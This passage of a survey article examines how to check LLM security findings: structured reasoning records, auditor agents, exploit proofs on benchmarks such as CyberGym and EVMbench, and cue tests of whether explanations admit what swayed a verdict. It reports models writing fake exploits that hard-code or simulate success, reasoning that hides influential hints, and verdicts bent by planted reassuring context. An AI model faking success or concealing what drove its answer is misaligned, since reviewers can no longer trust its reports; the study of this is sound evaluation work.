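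Mistral Large's results do not fit Hu and colleagues' conclusion that LLM judges have trouble noticing what is absent. The model caught at least 94% of the scope errors and incomplete traces, with false alarm rates of 2% or less, clearly better than the parser. It was much less reliable on paths and dead code, where its false alarm rates were 9% to 26%. The structured format may therefore help a good judge as much as it helps a parser, but a team would have to test its judge to know whether it is good.

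The choice of judge also affects how many unsupported assumptions VERA catches. VERA uses a language model to detect these errors, which include the one in the cache example. It caught 20% to 47% of them with GPT-4.1 as the judge, 41% to 55% with DeepSeek-V3, and at least 90% with Mistral Large.

Planted errors are tidier than natural ones, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether the eight types cover the errors models really make. They gave the judges 3,000 unaltered records and asked them to report any errors, without listing the types. Of the 41,365 errors the judges reported, all but 21 fitted one of the eight types. The judges agreed far less on the number of errors. DeepSeek-V3 reported about 21,000, twice as many as either of the other judges found in the same records.

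### Errors behind correct verdicts

Hu and colleagues then ran VERA on the work of six models. Five of them produced a readable record at least 97% of the time, but Nemotron 3 Nano failed on a quarter of its attempts. Records with correct verdicts had about as many errors as those with wrong ones:

| Check | Failure rate, correct verdicts | Failure rate, wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 51% | 48% |
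| Path labels | 23% | 22% |
| Complete trace | 31% | 31% |
| Changes of state | 39% | 39% |
| Consistent verdict | 64% | 59% |

So a correct verdict is not evidence that the record is free of errors. An error in the record also hardly helps a reviewer predict whether the verdict is wrong. Figures from Hu and colleagues' comparison of VERA with LLM judges imply that VERA found at least one error in more than 90% of the analyses, so a team that discarded every finding with an error would discard nearly all of them. VERA is more useful for pointing a reviewer to a particular claim than for filtering findings.

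Some of these errors may also be clerical. The record is hard to fill in completely, and a model can leave a call out of the scope block and still name the right root cause. The failure rates therefore cannot be compared directly with the 30.3% of correct verdicts that had a wrong reason, as judged by graders who knew the root cause.

The pairs of vulnerable and patched code are better evidence that the analysis itself is faulty. In 56.9% of 777 pairs, both versions failed the check for a consistent verdict, and in 32.3% the errors matched across all the checks. The models seem to have made the same mistakes whether or not the code was vulnerable.

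Incomplete excerpts caused a different problem for claims that a program never releases a resource, because a reviewer has to follow every path out of the function, including those that continue in other files. The models flagged 75% of the real flaws of this type, but also 73% of the safe functions. One record contained a call to `nullify(image)` that does not exist in the source. For this type of finding, the reviewer needs to open the other files before judging the explanation.

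### The 87% of errors that free-form judging missed

*Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* reports that LLM judges of free-form explanations missed 87% of the errors that VERA found. In one of Sonnet 5's analyses of `disk_seqf_stop`, a pointer becomes null and the next step dereferences it, yet the property audit reports no null-pointer flaw. VERA caught the contradiction by comparing the entries. The free-form judge approved the analysis and praised it for "tracing all relevant pointer/state paths". The jury of models that accepted a false argument about `strlen` made a similar mistake.

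The 87% figure is still uncertain. In the main comparison, the free-form judges read prose explanations while VERA read structured records, so some of the "missed" errors may not have been in the text the judges saw. The calculation also treats every error that VERA reports as real. The published agreement rates imply that a judge found no error in at most 59% to 78% of the analyses where VERA reported one, depending on the judge, so the 87% probably counts individual errors rather than analyses.

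When the prompt included the eight error types, the same judges found fault with most of the free-form explanations, and their overall results disagreed with their earlier ones in 57% to 76% of cases. A clean report from an LLM judge may therefore depend more on the prompt than on the explanation.

### A second model as auditor

Fang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, make the audit part of the search for vulnerabilities. Their system starts from suspicious lines and uses program analysis to trace where the variables come from and where they go, across files if necessary. It collects the relevant lines into an evidence trace. Before giving a verdict, a verifier agent must argue first that an attacker could exploit the code and then that the code is safe, citing line numbers from the trace in both arguments.

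An audit agent then checks that each cited line exists and supports the claim. It also looks for four kinds of bad argument: relying on a protection that is not on the path, guessing about unseen code, repeating the initial suspicion without checking it, and trusting a library without evidence. It can overturn a verdict only if it names a specific flaw that affects the conclusion. In one case, the verifier reported an overflow at a call that writes formatted text into a buffer. The call takes the buffer's size as a limit, and no evidence showed that the text exceeded it, so the audit agent changed the verdict to "safe".

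The test used 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. The auditor overturned 186 of 870 verdicts, nearly all from "vulnerable" to "safe". Of those changes, 105 were right and 81 were wrong.

| | Without the auditor | With the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions caught | 69.0% | 50.3% |
| Patched functions flagged | 60.9% | 36.8% |
| Pairs with both verdicts correct | 94 | 122 |

Overturning a verdict was thus correct 56% of the time. This is only modestly better than overturning verdicts at random, since 47% of the verifier's "vulnerable" verdicts were false alarms. The whole process costs about $0.09 per function, which is cheap enough to run on every finding, but a team that relies on it will miss real vulnerabilities.

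Out-of-bounds writes, null pointers and out-of-bounds reads accounted for more of the wrong vetoes than any other types of flaw, and all three often depend on a missing check. An evidence trace is made up of existing lines of code, so it can't cite a check that nobody wrote. When the verifier correctly inferred a flaw from a missing check, the auditor tended to reject the inference as speculation. A human reviewer who insists on a line number for every claim would make the same mistake. To support a claim such as "nothing checks the length", an explanation has to identify the code path and let the reviewer read all of it.

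Both agents run on the same model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so they may share misunderstandings. Fang and colleagues also score the final verdicts, not the explanations, so their results don't show how often a surviving argument gives the correct root cause.

### Training a model to link its steps

Another approach is to train the model to write steps that are easier to check. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do this with DAGVUL in *Beyond True or False*, the later version of their study of wrong reasons. The name refers to a directed acyclic graph, a set of points joined by arrows that never form a loop. In DAGVUL's output, the first points are facts from the code, such as a buffer's size. Later points are inferences, which must cite earlier points by number ("Step 3"). The last points are conclusions that either a flaw exists or a protection works.

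Training began with 8,157 worked examples. Reinforcement learning followed, in which the model tries an answer and receives a score. The score combined two signals:

*R* = ω₁ · δ_close + ω₂ · δ_final

Here δ_close indicates whether every chain of steps reaches a conclusion, which a simple program can check. δ_final is another model's judgement of whether the conclusion matches the known root cause. The weights ω₁ and ω₂ balance the two. The training ran on eight A800 graphics processors, so the main expense comes before the first audit, as does the work of preparing thousands of examples with known causes.

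On 114 code samples, half of them vulnerable, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way reached 91.7% reasoning precision and 57.9% reasoning recall. It identified 33 vulnerable samples with the right reason and raised three false alarms. The untrained model, prompted to think step by step, identified 44 with the right reason but raised 33 false alarms. With DAGVUL, a reviewer therefore has 30 fewer false alarms to check but gets 11 fewer correctly explained vulnerabilities.

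Neither part of the score checks the facts at the start of a chain. A model could misstate a buffer's size, build a well-structured argument on that error and still receive the reward for completing the chain. It would also receive the other reward if its conclusion happened to be right. The trained Qwen3 model completed its chains in only 73.3% of cases, up from 32.9%. Numbered steps do help the reviewer, who can follow the citations from a false step to everything that depends on it.

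### Training a model to prefer better explanations

In *R2Vul*, Weyssow, Li and colleagues (2025) train small models on pairs of explanations. For each function, a larger model writes one explanation for the correct label and another for the opposite label. If the function is vulnerable, the larger model therefore also writes a persuasive argument that it is safe. The small model learns to give the explanation for the correct label a higher probability. The dataset has more than 18,000 examples in five programming languages, and training needed only one H100 GPU.

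For 100 functions, two human annotators ranked R2Vul's explanation first in 92% and 93% of cases, ahead of those from a prompted model of the same size and an older trained model. Two LLM judges had almost the same preferences. They also rated the explanations highly for completeness and clarity, and somewhat lower for how much they would help a developer act.

None of these ratings involved checking claims one by one. In Weyssow and colleagues' showcase examples, R2Vul's explanation is correct that a Java method builds a file path from unchecked input. The explanation also includes a warning that an attacker could delete system files or change configuration files, although the examples describe the method as creating a directory.

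The training also leaves out the error that matters most here, a wrong reason for the right verdict. Weyssow and colleagues define flawed reasoning as reasoning that supports the wrong verdict. An explanation that calls `get_conn_text` vulnerable but blames `sprintf` would support the right verdict, so their method of making pairs isn't designed to produce it as a bad example. R2Vul learns to tell an argument for the right verdict from an argument for the wrong one, but that doesn't require it to tell a correct reason from a plausible but wrong one.

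### Why a grounded record may not be faithful

The model writes VERA's record because the prompt asks for it, and the record is not a recording of how the model reached its verdict. Suppose a model labels a function vulnerable because it resembles one from its training data, then fills in the record with variables, operations and paths that all match the source code. The record would pass every check and be grounded, at least as far as the checks reach, but it would not be faithful to the model's actual reason for the verdict.

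Consistency checks can show that the conclusion agrees with the steps written above it, but not that those steps produced it. Hu and colleagues suggest that VERA can reveal whether a model found a bug for the right reasons, but comparing text with code cannot establish that. Nor does an error in the record prove that the model reasoned badly, since it may have reached its verdict sensibly and then described the process poorly. Asking for the record may also change the verdict.

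The same limit is visible in the training data for DAGVUL and R2Vul. In both cases, a larger model already had the answer when it wrote the explanations, so the smaller models learned from after-the-fact justifications.

Some older detectors offer evidence other than text. LineVul, a small model that classifies functions, can highlight the lines that received the most weight in part of its network. *UNTRUSTVUL* (Tung, Du and colleagues, 2025) checks whether the highlighted lines resemble known vulnerable lines or affect any that do, without needing to know the true flaw. LineVul correctly flagged one function that opens a file unsafely, with nearly 100% confidence, but it put only 8% of the weight on the flawed line and 45% on two lines in a different branch. Tung and colleagues present their method as a test of whether the highlights are reasonable, not whether they are faithful. Customers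 of a commercial model usually cannot see the equivalent of LineVul's internal weights.

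## Checking an exploit example

The checks described so far involve reading, while a proof of concept (PoC) gives the reviewer something to run. If it works, it shows that a specified input produces a specified effect in a specified build of the program, meaning the executable compiled from particular source code with particular settings. An explanation can't establish this, because even if every claim in it matches the supplied code, a check in another file may stop the attack. Only running the whole program takes that check into account.

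For memory flaws, the effect is usually a crash. An out-of-bounds read often causes no visible trouble, so researchers compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and other risky steps. When a check fails, the sanitizer stops the program and prints the type of error and the functions that led to it. Other flaws need other evidence, such as the contents of a file that an outsider should not be able to read, or money that has left an account.

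The build matters because one flaw can have several effects. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) describes two recorded failures caused by the same missing check, which lets a program accept a negative length. In one, from a 32-bit build, the program tries to allocate two gigabytes of memory and fails. In the other, a sanitizer stops the program because it tries to copy a negative number of bytes.

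### Five steps

Published validation procedures differ, but between them they include these steps:

1. Run the PoC in a clean environment and confirm that the effect occurs reliably.
2. Observe the effect with something other than the PoC itself or the model that wrote it.
3. Run the PoC on the patched version, where the effect should disappear.
4. Compare the place where the program fails with the claimed root cause.
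5. Check that a real attacker could meet the conditions that the PoC assumes.

A new finding has no patched version, so the third step has to wait until someone writes a fix.

The fourth step can expose a wrong explanation that a reader has missed. In the cache function discussed earlier, a model identified the wrong line as the cause of a use-after-free. A sanitizer's report usually shows where the program freed the memory and where it later used that memory. Here, the report would show the call to `free` and the log message. The line that the model identified would run without error.

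### PoCs that only appear to work

A program can print "success" without attacking anything. *Ulysses* (2026) therefore criticises agents that rely on a language model to judge whether an exploit worked. Its system for confirming flaws in web software verifies the exploit's effects separately while the software runs.

In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) measured how much difference such a check makes. They asked three models from 2025 to write PoCs for 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. Each PoC had to be a Java program that checked whether its attack worked and printed a success marker if it did. In some runs, a static analyser also gave the model a path through the project's code, and the PoC then had to reach the end of that path.

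Of 338 runs, 116 produced a PoC that passed these tests. The researchers reran these 116 programs, recorded which lines of code executed, and compared them with the vulnerable location known from the developers' fix. Only 65 programs reached that location, and they covered 12 of the 20 vulnerabilities.

Gezgin and colleagues read the failures and found several recurring kinds:

| Kind of failure | What the program did |
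|---|---|
| Hard-coded | Supplied the expected outcome from a component of its own |
| Simulation | Contained its own copy of the faulty logic and attacked the copy |
| Bad validation | Printed a success message even after its own check had failed |
| Not malicious | Produced the expected file through an ordinary, permitted call |
| Force try | Called many methods with different arguments in the hope that one would work |

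One simulation involved plexus-archiver, a library that unpacks archives. The library's real flaw lets a crafted archive write files outside the intended folder. The model wrote its own unpacking method with the same flaw, used it to write a file outside the intended folder, and reported success. The model's program never called the library's unpacking code, so it would have reported success even against a repaired version.

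Some failures began before the PoC, when an earlier step gave the model a description that was too general or a path unrelated to the flaw. Requiring the program to follow a path still helped. A smaller share of runs passed the first tests, but those that did were more likely to reach the vulnerable location. Without a required path, 52 of 60 runs passed, and 22 of those (42%) reached the location. With one, 64 of 278 passed, and 43 of those (67%) reached it.

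The figure of 65 may still be too high. The recording shows only that the program entered the vulnerable method, which a harmless call would also do. The researchers examined by hand only the PoCs that failed this test. Running the PoCs on the patched version, which the procedure did not include, would have caught some of the remaining doubtful cases.

### CyberGym

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark based on comparing the vulnerable and patched versions of programs. It covers 1,507 old flaws in 188 open-source projects. The flaws come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds large numbers of random inputs to programs and records the crashes. In the main task, an agent receives the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to write an input that triggers it. The agent can test inputs on the vulnerable version without limit, but never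 sees the patched one. It succeeds if its input causes a sanitizer crash in the vulnerable version and none in the patched version.

In 2025, the best agent without extended reasoning, which used Claude Sonnet 4, succeeded on 17.9% of the tasks. GPT-5 with extended reasoning succeeded on 22.0%. In a run Ding and Wu published in November 2026, Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 succeeded on 85.3%.

Wang and colleagues assume that a successful input reproduces the specific flaw the patch addresses. Ding and Wu tested this assumption on GLM-5.3's 1,286 successful PoCs. They first compared each crash with the original one recorded for the task, and counted the flaw as the same if the error type and the project's three innermost functions matched. Otherwise, a language model traced both crashes back through the source code and judged whether they had the same cause. Of the PoCs, 89 triggered a different flaw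 and another 10 gave too little evidence to decide. Without these 99, the success rate falls to 78.8%.

### A working PoC for the wrong flaw

One of the 89 involves HarfBuzz, a library that arranges the characters of a font into readable text. The task was to trigger a flaw in how HarfBuzz reads certain substitution tables, which control when it replaces one character shape with another. GLM-5.3's input crashes the vulnerable version but not the patched one, so it counted as a success on CyberGym.

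But the input contains no table of the relevant kind. HarfBuzz crashes while reading a different part of the font, in a format called CFF, where it uses a number from the file as an index without checking it. The patched version does not crash because the developers made more than one change between the two versions, and one of them happened to fix this index.

The PoC therefore demonstrates a real flaw but isn't evidence of the one in the task. A finding that combined this PoC with an explanation of the substitution tables would pass the first three steps and fail the fourth. If a developer applied only the patch for the tables, the input would still crash the program, because that patch doesn't change the CFF code.

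The count of 89 is uncertain because no independent reviewers have checked the judgements, and a language model made most of the difficult ones. Ding and Wu also found 110 tasks in which the description and the patch both point to a different flaw from the recorded crash. These tasks account for 28 of the 89 wrong PoCs, and in them the agent may have been following the description. In tasks where they found no such inconsistency, 39 of 1,052 successful PoCs (3.7%) triggered a different flaw.

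The comparison with the patched version can also reject a good PoC. In rawspeed, a library that decodes camera images, the developers added a missing check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version in the right place, but it also crashed the patched version, apparently in the code for green pixels, so CyberGym counted it as a failure. Of the 149 PoCs that crashed both versions, Ding and Wu judged that 20 had triggered the intended flaw.

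### EVMbench and its re-evaluation

Smart contracts are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money, so a grader can easily measure the effect of an attack by checking who has the money afterwards. According to OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026), an agent in the benchmark's exploit tasks has to drain funds from a contract on an isolated test blockchain. The grader then replays the agent's transactions and checks the result on the chain, without needing to read the agent's account of what it did.

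Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, repeated these tasks with 15 combinations of models and settings. They also built a second test, part of their ReEVMBench, from 22 real attacks that took place after mid-February 2026, when the models were already finished or nearly finished. For each one, the agent received a copy of the blockchain from just before the attack and had six hours to find a profitable exploit.

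| Test | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| EVMbench exploit tasks, OpenAI | Funds drained, confirmed by replay | 71.0% (GPT-5.3-Codex) |
| The same tasks, Peng and colleagues | The same, with partial credit for part of the funds | 61.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) |
| 22 real attacks, exploit | A net profit for the attacker after replay | 0 of 110 attempts |
| 22 real attacks, detection only | An LLM judge finds the known flaw in the agent's report | 65.0% (Claude Opus 4.6, 13 of 20) |

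OpenAI's announcement gives 117 vulnerabilities for the whole benchmark, whereas Peng and colleagues used 120. They cite an original top score of 72.2%, but when they reran GPT-5.3-Codex, which led OpenAI's results, it scored between 41.4% and 49.7%, depending on how much reasoning they allowed. The exploit tasks contain only 24 vulnerabilities, so a few lucky or unlucky attempts can move a score by ten points.

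AI could already develop such exploits at the time, despite the zero on real attacks. In a project for Anthropic's fellowship programme, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested older models on contracts that thieves had attacked after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 developed exploits worth $4.6 million in total. The set-up and the choice of contracts must therefore explain part of Peng and colleagues' result. Models have also improved since early 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, another test of exploitation.

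### When the PoC assumes too much

OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, reviewed part of EVMbench's answer key and disputed four vulnerabilities that the benchmark rates as high severity. Two of its objections are about what the proof-of-concept exploits assume.

In one case, a contract lets people exchange shares in a pool for money. The claim was that an attacker could drain the pool by calling the function again before the first call had finished. The proof of concept correctly shows that the attacker's balance is out of date during the second call, but this doesn't make the theft possible, because the contract still subtracts every withdrawal in the end. If someone with 100 shares tried to hand back 60 twice, the second subtraction would take the balance below zero, the contract would stop with an error, and the blockchain would undo both payments. Someone with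 enough shares for both withdrawals would get about as much as from handing back the same total at once.

In the other case, the PoC relies on a subtraction that goes below zero and comes out as a huge number. Old versions of Solidity, the contract's language, worked this way, but the contract requires a version that stops with an error instead. The exploit would therefore work only on a build that nobody would run.

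OpenZeppelin sells audits and is developing AI tools, so it is not a neutral judge of a competitor's benchmark. But its arguments are specific enough to check against the contracts, and they concern entries that people had already accepted as the benchmark's correct answers. When a proof of concept runs, a reviewer should still check whether the last line of its output shows stolen money or only an odd intermediate value.

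### How the AI Cyber Challenge scored proofs

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC), in which automated systems searched open-source software for flaws and repaired them. DARPA (2025) announced a final with seven teams and $8.5 million in prizes. To score for finding a flaw, a system had to submit a "proof of vulnerability", the competition's name for a PoC. This was input data for a harness, a small program that passes the data to the code under test.

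Under the scoring guide from AIxCC (2025), the organisers rejected a proof if they could not reproduce the crash reliably, and the rejection lowered the team's accuracy score. If the crash was reproducible but came from the harness and not the software, the proof scored no points but carried no penalty. The same applied to a second proof of a flaw that the team had already demonstrated. The organisers could also review submissions after the round.

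Not every submission needed a proof. A team could submit a patch alone, but according to Trail of Bits' *AIxCC finals* (2025), a patch with a proof earned much more.

A system could submit a written description of its finding to show that it understood the flaw, but according to the guide, this did not affect its score. In another task, the organisers sent out vulnerability reports, some of them possibly wrong, and each system had to mark them as correct or incorrect and justify its answer. Under the guide's rules, any justification that is not empty is acceptable.

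### What a PoC leaves open

A competition can reasonably ignore explanations because its purpose is to find and fix flaws, but its results then can't serve as evidence about the explanations. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* makes the same distinction, noting that running the code confirms whether a bug exists but not whether the reasoning about it is sound.

A PoC also doesn't show how the model found the flaw. In CyberGym, an agent can trigger a crash by trial and error and only then write an explanation that fits. Its final input could be identical to that of an agent that understood the flaw from the start.

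When an agent produces no PoC, the reviewer learns something about the agent's effort and skill, but little about the code. In 2025, the best agents failed on roughly four out of five CyberGym tasks, even though every flaw in CyberGym comes with a working PoC from OSS-Fuzz. Thieves had already robbed every contract in Peng and colleagues' second test, but the agents couldn't produce a single profitable exploit, even though they recognised many of the flaws.

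How easily a reviewer can check an exploit also depends on the type of flaw. CyberGym covers memory errors, mainly in C and C++, which sanitizers can detect. A program that shows one customer another customer's invoices doesn't crash, so a reviewer has to know who is allowed to see which invoices before treating the output as proof of a flaw.

A "safe" verdict is even harder to support because it is a claim about every input. One example can show that some input causes harm, but short of a formal proof, no comparable check can show that none does. Long testing without a crash is weaker evidence than it seems. Wang and colleagues cite research in which automated testing took a median of 324 days to reveal a flaw in OSS-Fuzz projects.

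One of the EVMbench contracts has two flaws in how it checks signatures, and none of the 26 combinations of models and settings that Peng and colleagues tested found either of them. Claude Opus 4.6 even listed "Checkpointer and Chained Signatures" among the secure parts, although one of the flaws lets an attacker use chained signatures to bypass the checkpointer. A reader of that verdict had no failed exploit to look at, only the model's explanation and the code. Readers therefore depend most on explanations when a PoC cannot check the verdict.

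### When a confirmed effect is enough

For many decisions, these gaps don't matter much. Someone deciding whether a finding deserves attention, or whether to delay a release, mainly needs to know that the flaw is real, and a working PoC shows that even if the explanation contains errors. A PoC also saves the work of reproducing the flaw. Wang and colleagues cite an estimate that experts need about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report, and *Ulysses* estimates that about half of a sample of published advisories had no proof of an exploit.

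A stronger demonstration can also help settle how serious a flaw is. *CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents work without source code, separately scores whether an agent's input causes the expected crash and whether its exploit retrieves a secret from the target. A crash alone would not show that an attacker could get the secret. When an agent does retrieve it, an audit of the agent's recorded steps confirms how.

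OpenAI used a similar distinction on a much larger scale in November 2026. Its automated system identified 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel and exploited 948 of them to gain administrator access, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026). OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* puts the cost of the run at $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploited flaw. These demonstrations would be more useful for deciding which flaws to patch first than 1,724 well-written explanations. The other 776 flaws may be harmless, or may be exploitable with a better attempt.

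The argument is weaker for repairs. A developer can rerun the PoC after a fix, which catches the worst mistakes, such as a repair that follows the wrong explanation in the cache example. But a PoC tests only one route to the flaw, and a patch might stop one input and let another through. The AI Cyber Challenge therefore tested patches against proofs from all the teams and from the organisers.

Human developers also make this mistake, even when they have a reproducible crash. Ding and Wu judged that in 178 of CyberGym's tasks, the patched version still contains part of the original flaw, for example in a second copy of the same code. They based most of these judgements on reading the code rather than running it, and a blind review of 25 cases from the wider category overturned two. They did confirm the problem in htslib, a library for genetic data, by running the program. The developers had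 added a bounds check that was off by one, and an input that Ding and Wu made still crashed the patched version. GLM-5.3's PoC for the same flaw crashed only the vulnerable version, so a developer who tested the fix with it would not have seen that the fix was incomplete.

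## Testing whether the explanation admits what influenced the verdict

When a reader has only the explanation to go on, it matters whether the explanation reflects what determined the verdict. The usual way to find out is a cue test, in which an experimenter adds a known influence to the prompt and checks whether the explanation mentions it.

In an audit, the experimenter might give a model the same function twice, adding to only one prompt that an automated analysis has marked the code as safe. If the verdict changes from "vulnerable" to "safe", the added sentence probably caused the change, because the prompts are otherwise identical. The experimenter then checks whether the explanation cites the earlier analysis. An explanation that discusses only buffer lengths, for example, has left out something that influenced the verdict. The test needs no access to the model's internals, so outsiders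 can also run it on commercial models.

### Hints in multiple-choice questions

The test goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the researchers added misleading features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted systematically, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the features.

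In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic ran the test on two models trained to write long reasoning traces. They inserted six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its trace only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer, so a long trace is not evidence that the model has disclosed what influenced its answer. Further training that rewarded correct outcomes raised the rates only modestly before they levelled off.

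Young extended the test to 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, which all favoured the same wrong answer. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to that answer. The main analysis left out one kind of hint, which only reordered the options. The other five changed 10,276 answers, and Claude Sonnet 4, as the judge, found an acknowledgement of the hint in 69.7% of the traces. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

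| The hint tells the model that | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
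| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two graders' results for the professor hint differ by 43 percentage points, although both graded the same traces. The first grader, Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second accepted any trace with a phrase such as "the professor believes" and sent only the remaining traces to three language models. A trace that mentions the professor, contains a promise to solve the problem independently and then argues for the professor's answer could pass one grader and fail the other.

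DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the influential hints in Young's test, almost twice the rate in Anthropic's test. Young suggests that the difference comes from more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. An acknowledgement rate therefore can't be treated as a fixed property of a model.

These rates describe reasoning traces, which the reader of a security finding seldom sees. Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for words related to each hint, and found them in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young interprets the gap as suppression, but the prompt asked the models only to select an answer, so some replies may have been too short to mention the hint. A security finding normally includes a justification,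 so brevity is a less likely explanation for what it omits.

### Judges that leave out the labels

*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) used a task that is closer to an audit, because the model has to give both a verdict and a short reason. Six models compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories. The researchers attached a label to each text, such as its supposed year of writing, then swapped the labels and measured how much this changed how often the model preferred the first text.

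Claude 3 Haiku's preference shifted by 71 percentage points when the researchers swapped the labels "1950" and "2025" on the stories. GPT-4o's shifted by 30 points on the factual answers. Neither model mentioned the dates in any of its reasons. Across all labels, the models mentioned a label in their reasons for about 10% of the factual comparisons and 2% of the story comparisons. An earlier and smaller study, *The Silent Judge* (2025) by Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, found no such mentions from two models.

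These percentages are not comparable with Young's, because they include verdicts that the label did not change. Suppose a label changes 30 verdicts out of 100 and the model's explanations mention it in exactly those 30 cases. The rate is only 30%, even though every changed verdict came with an acknowledgement. A rate of zero is easier to interpret, because it means that none of the changed verdicts did.

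An explanation can also cite a cue that made little or no difference to the verdicts. When the labels gave the author's ethnicity, 46% of Qwen3-235B's reasons on the factual questions mentioned the labels, although swapping them shifted the model's preference by only 3 points. For Gemma 3 27B, 25% of the reasons mentioned them, and swapping them caused no overall shift.

### Who wrote the code, and what an earlier scan found

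An auditing model often receives information besides the code, such as the author's name, the wording of the request or the result of an earlier scan. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether such cues change security verdicts. They gave eight models, including GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the same C/C++, Java and Python functions with different introductions.

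| Cue | Reassuring version | Alarming version | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A principal security engineer who once worked at Google's Project Zero | A newly hired junior developer | 18.4% |
| Framing | Recognising safe code prevents unnecessary delays | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a serious breach | 33.2% |
| Earlier verdict | An automated analysis marked the code SAFE | An automated analysis marked the code VULNERABLE | 23.5% |

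The researchers also tried a second wording of each cue, and the averages cover both. The shifts are percentages of each model's detection rate with a neutral prompt, not percentage points. For a model that normally catches 60% of vulnerable functions, a relative shift of 33.2% would be a difference of about 20 percentage points between the two versions.

The reassuring versions often had the larger effect. With the framing in the table, the reminder about delays lowered detection on C/C++ code by an average of 25 points from the neutral prompt, while the warning about a breach hardly changed it. For four of the open-weight models, detection fell by 7 to 17 points when the prompt said a principal security engineer had written the code, and rose by at most 7 points when it said a junior developer had.

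Shahriar and colleagues report that the alarming cues didn't make the models better at finding flaws. When a cue led a model to flag a larger share of vulnerable C/C++ functions, the share of patched functions it flagged rose by almost as much.

Averages can also hide an influence. On the C/C++ code, Claude Sonnet 4.6's average differed by less than one point between the junior developer and the security engineer. But its verdict changed on 27 vulnerable functions. It caught 12 only when the author was the junior developer and the other 15 only when the author was the security engineer. Some of these changes may be random, since the overall difference was not statistically significant.

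The cues clearly influenced the verdicts, but the study can't show whether the explanations would have acknowledged them, because the researchers limited each explanation to ten words. In one case, GPT 5.2 called a function safe with the neutral prompt but vulnerable when the author was the security engineer. Its explanation was "Stores pointers to loop variable; potential dangling pointer." That flaw does not exist. The function's real weakness is that duplicate names in its input can crash the program. The explanation uses eight of the ten words, which leaves too little room to mention the author.

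Shahriar and colleagues go further and argue that the models reach a verdict from the context and then invent a justification. Their best evidence is a set of nine vulnerable functions that GPT 5.2 flagged only when the engineer was the author. It named the real flaw in two, was partly right in two and was wrong in five. This fits their interpretation, but the model could instead have examined the code more closely and made mistakes. Some influence from context may be sensible, as Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge, because a junior developer's code may deserve a closer look. Letting a reassuring cue influence the verdict is harder to defend, because an author's reputation does not remove a flaw and anyone who controls such cues can exploit them.

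### True and false notes from a static analyser

An author's reputation gives the model no specific claim about the code to check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao studied cues that a model could check against the function it was auditing. They wrote a static analyser for C and C++ that lists each risky operation, the checks that protect it and anything the function fails to guarantee. They gave models true or false versions of these notes. The study covers 916 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, 11 model configurations from four companies, and 16,572 audits.

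A false assurance was a note to the model that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing. According to one such note, line 12 checks whether an index is negative, but that line contains only `return -1;`. A false alarm was a note that a patched function lacked a check it contained. Liu and Gao compared the effect of each false note with the effect of true notes about the same operations, so that the presence of a note could not explain the difference.

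The results for deepseek-chat, a DeepSeek model that ran without a separate reasoning mode, were:

| | False assurances about vulnerable code | False alarms about patched code |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts with true notes | 75% | 67% |
| Correct verdicts with false notes | 64% | 79% |
| Answers that disputed a note | 28% | 80% |
| False claims refuted when told to check each one | 76% | 79% |

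False assurances made the model miss more vulnerabilities, but false alarms made it more accurate. Its answers suggest that this is because it verified the alarms more often. When told in a note that a check was missing, the model usually looked at the line, found the check and cleared the function, but when told that a check existed, it more often repeated the claim without verifying it.

The dispute rates come from a search for phrases such as "false positive". In a sample of answers, this search missed about a quarter of the disputes. Two LLM annotators put the rates in that sample at 43–50% for false assurances and 70–81% for false alarms across the DeepSeek models. The gap is therefore smaller than in the table, but still large.

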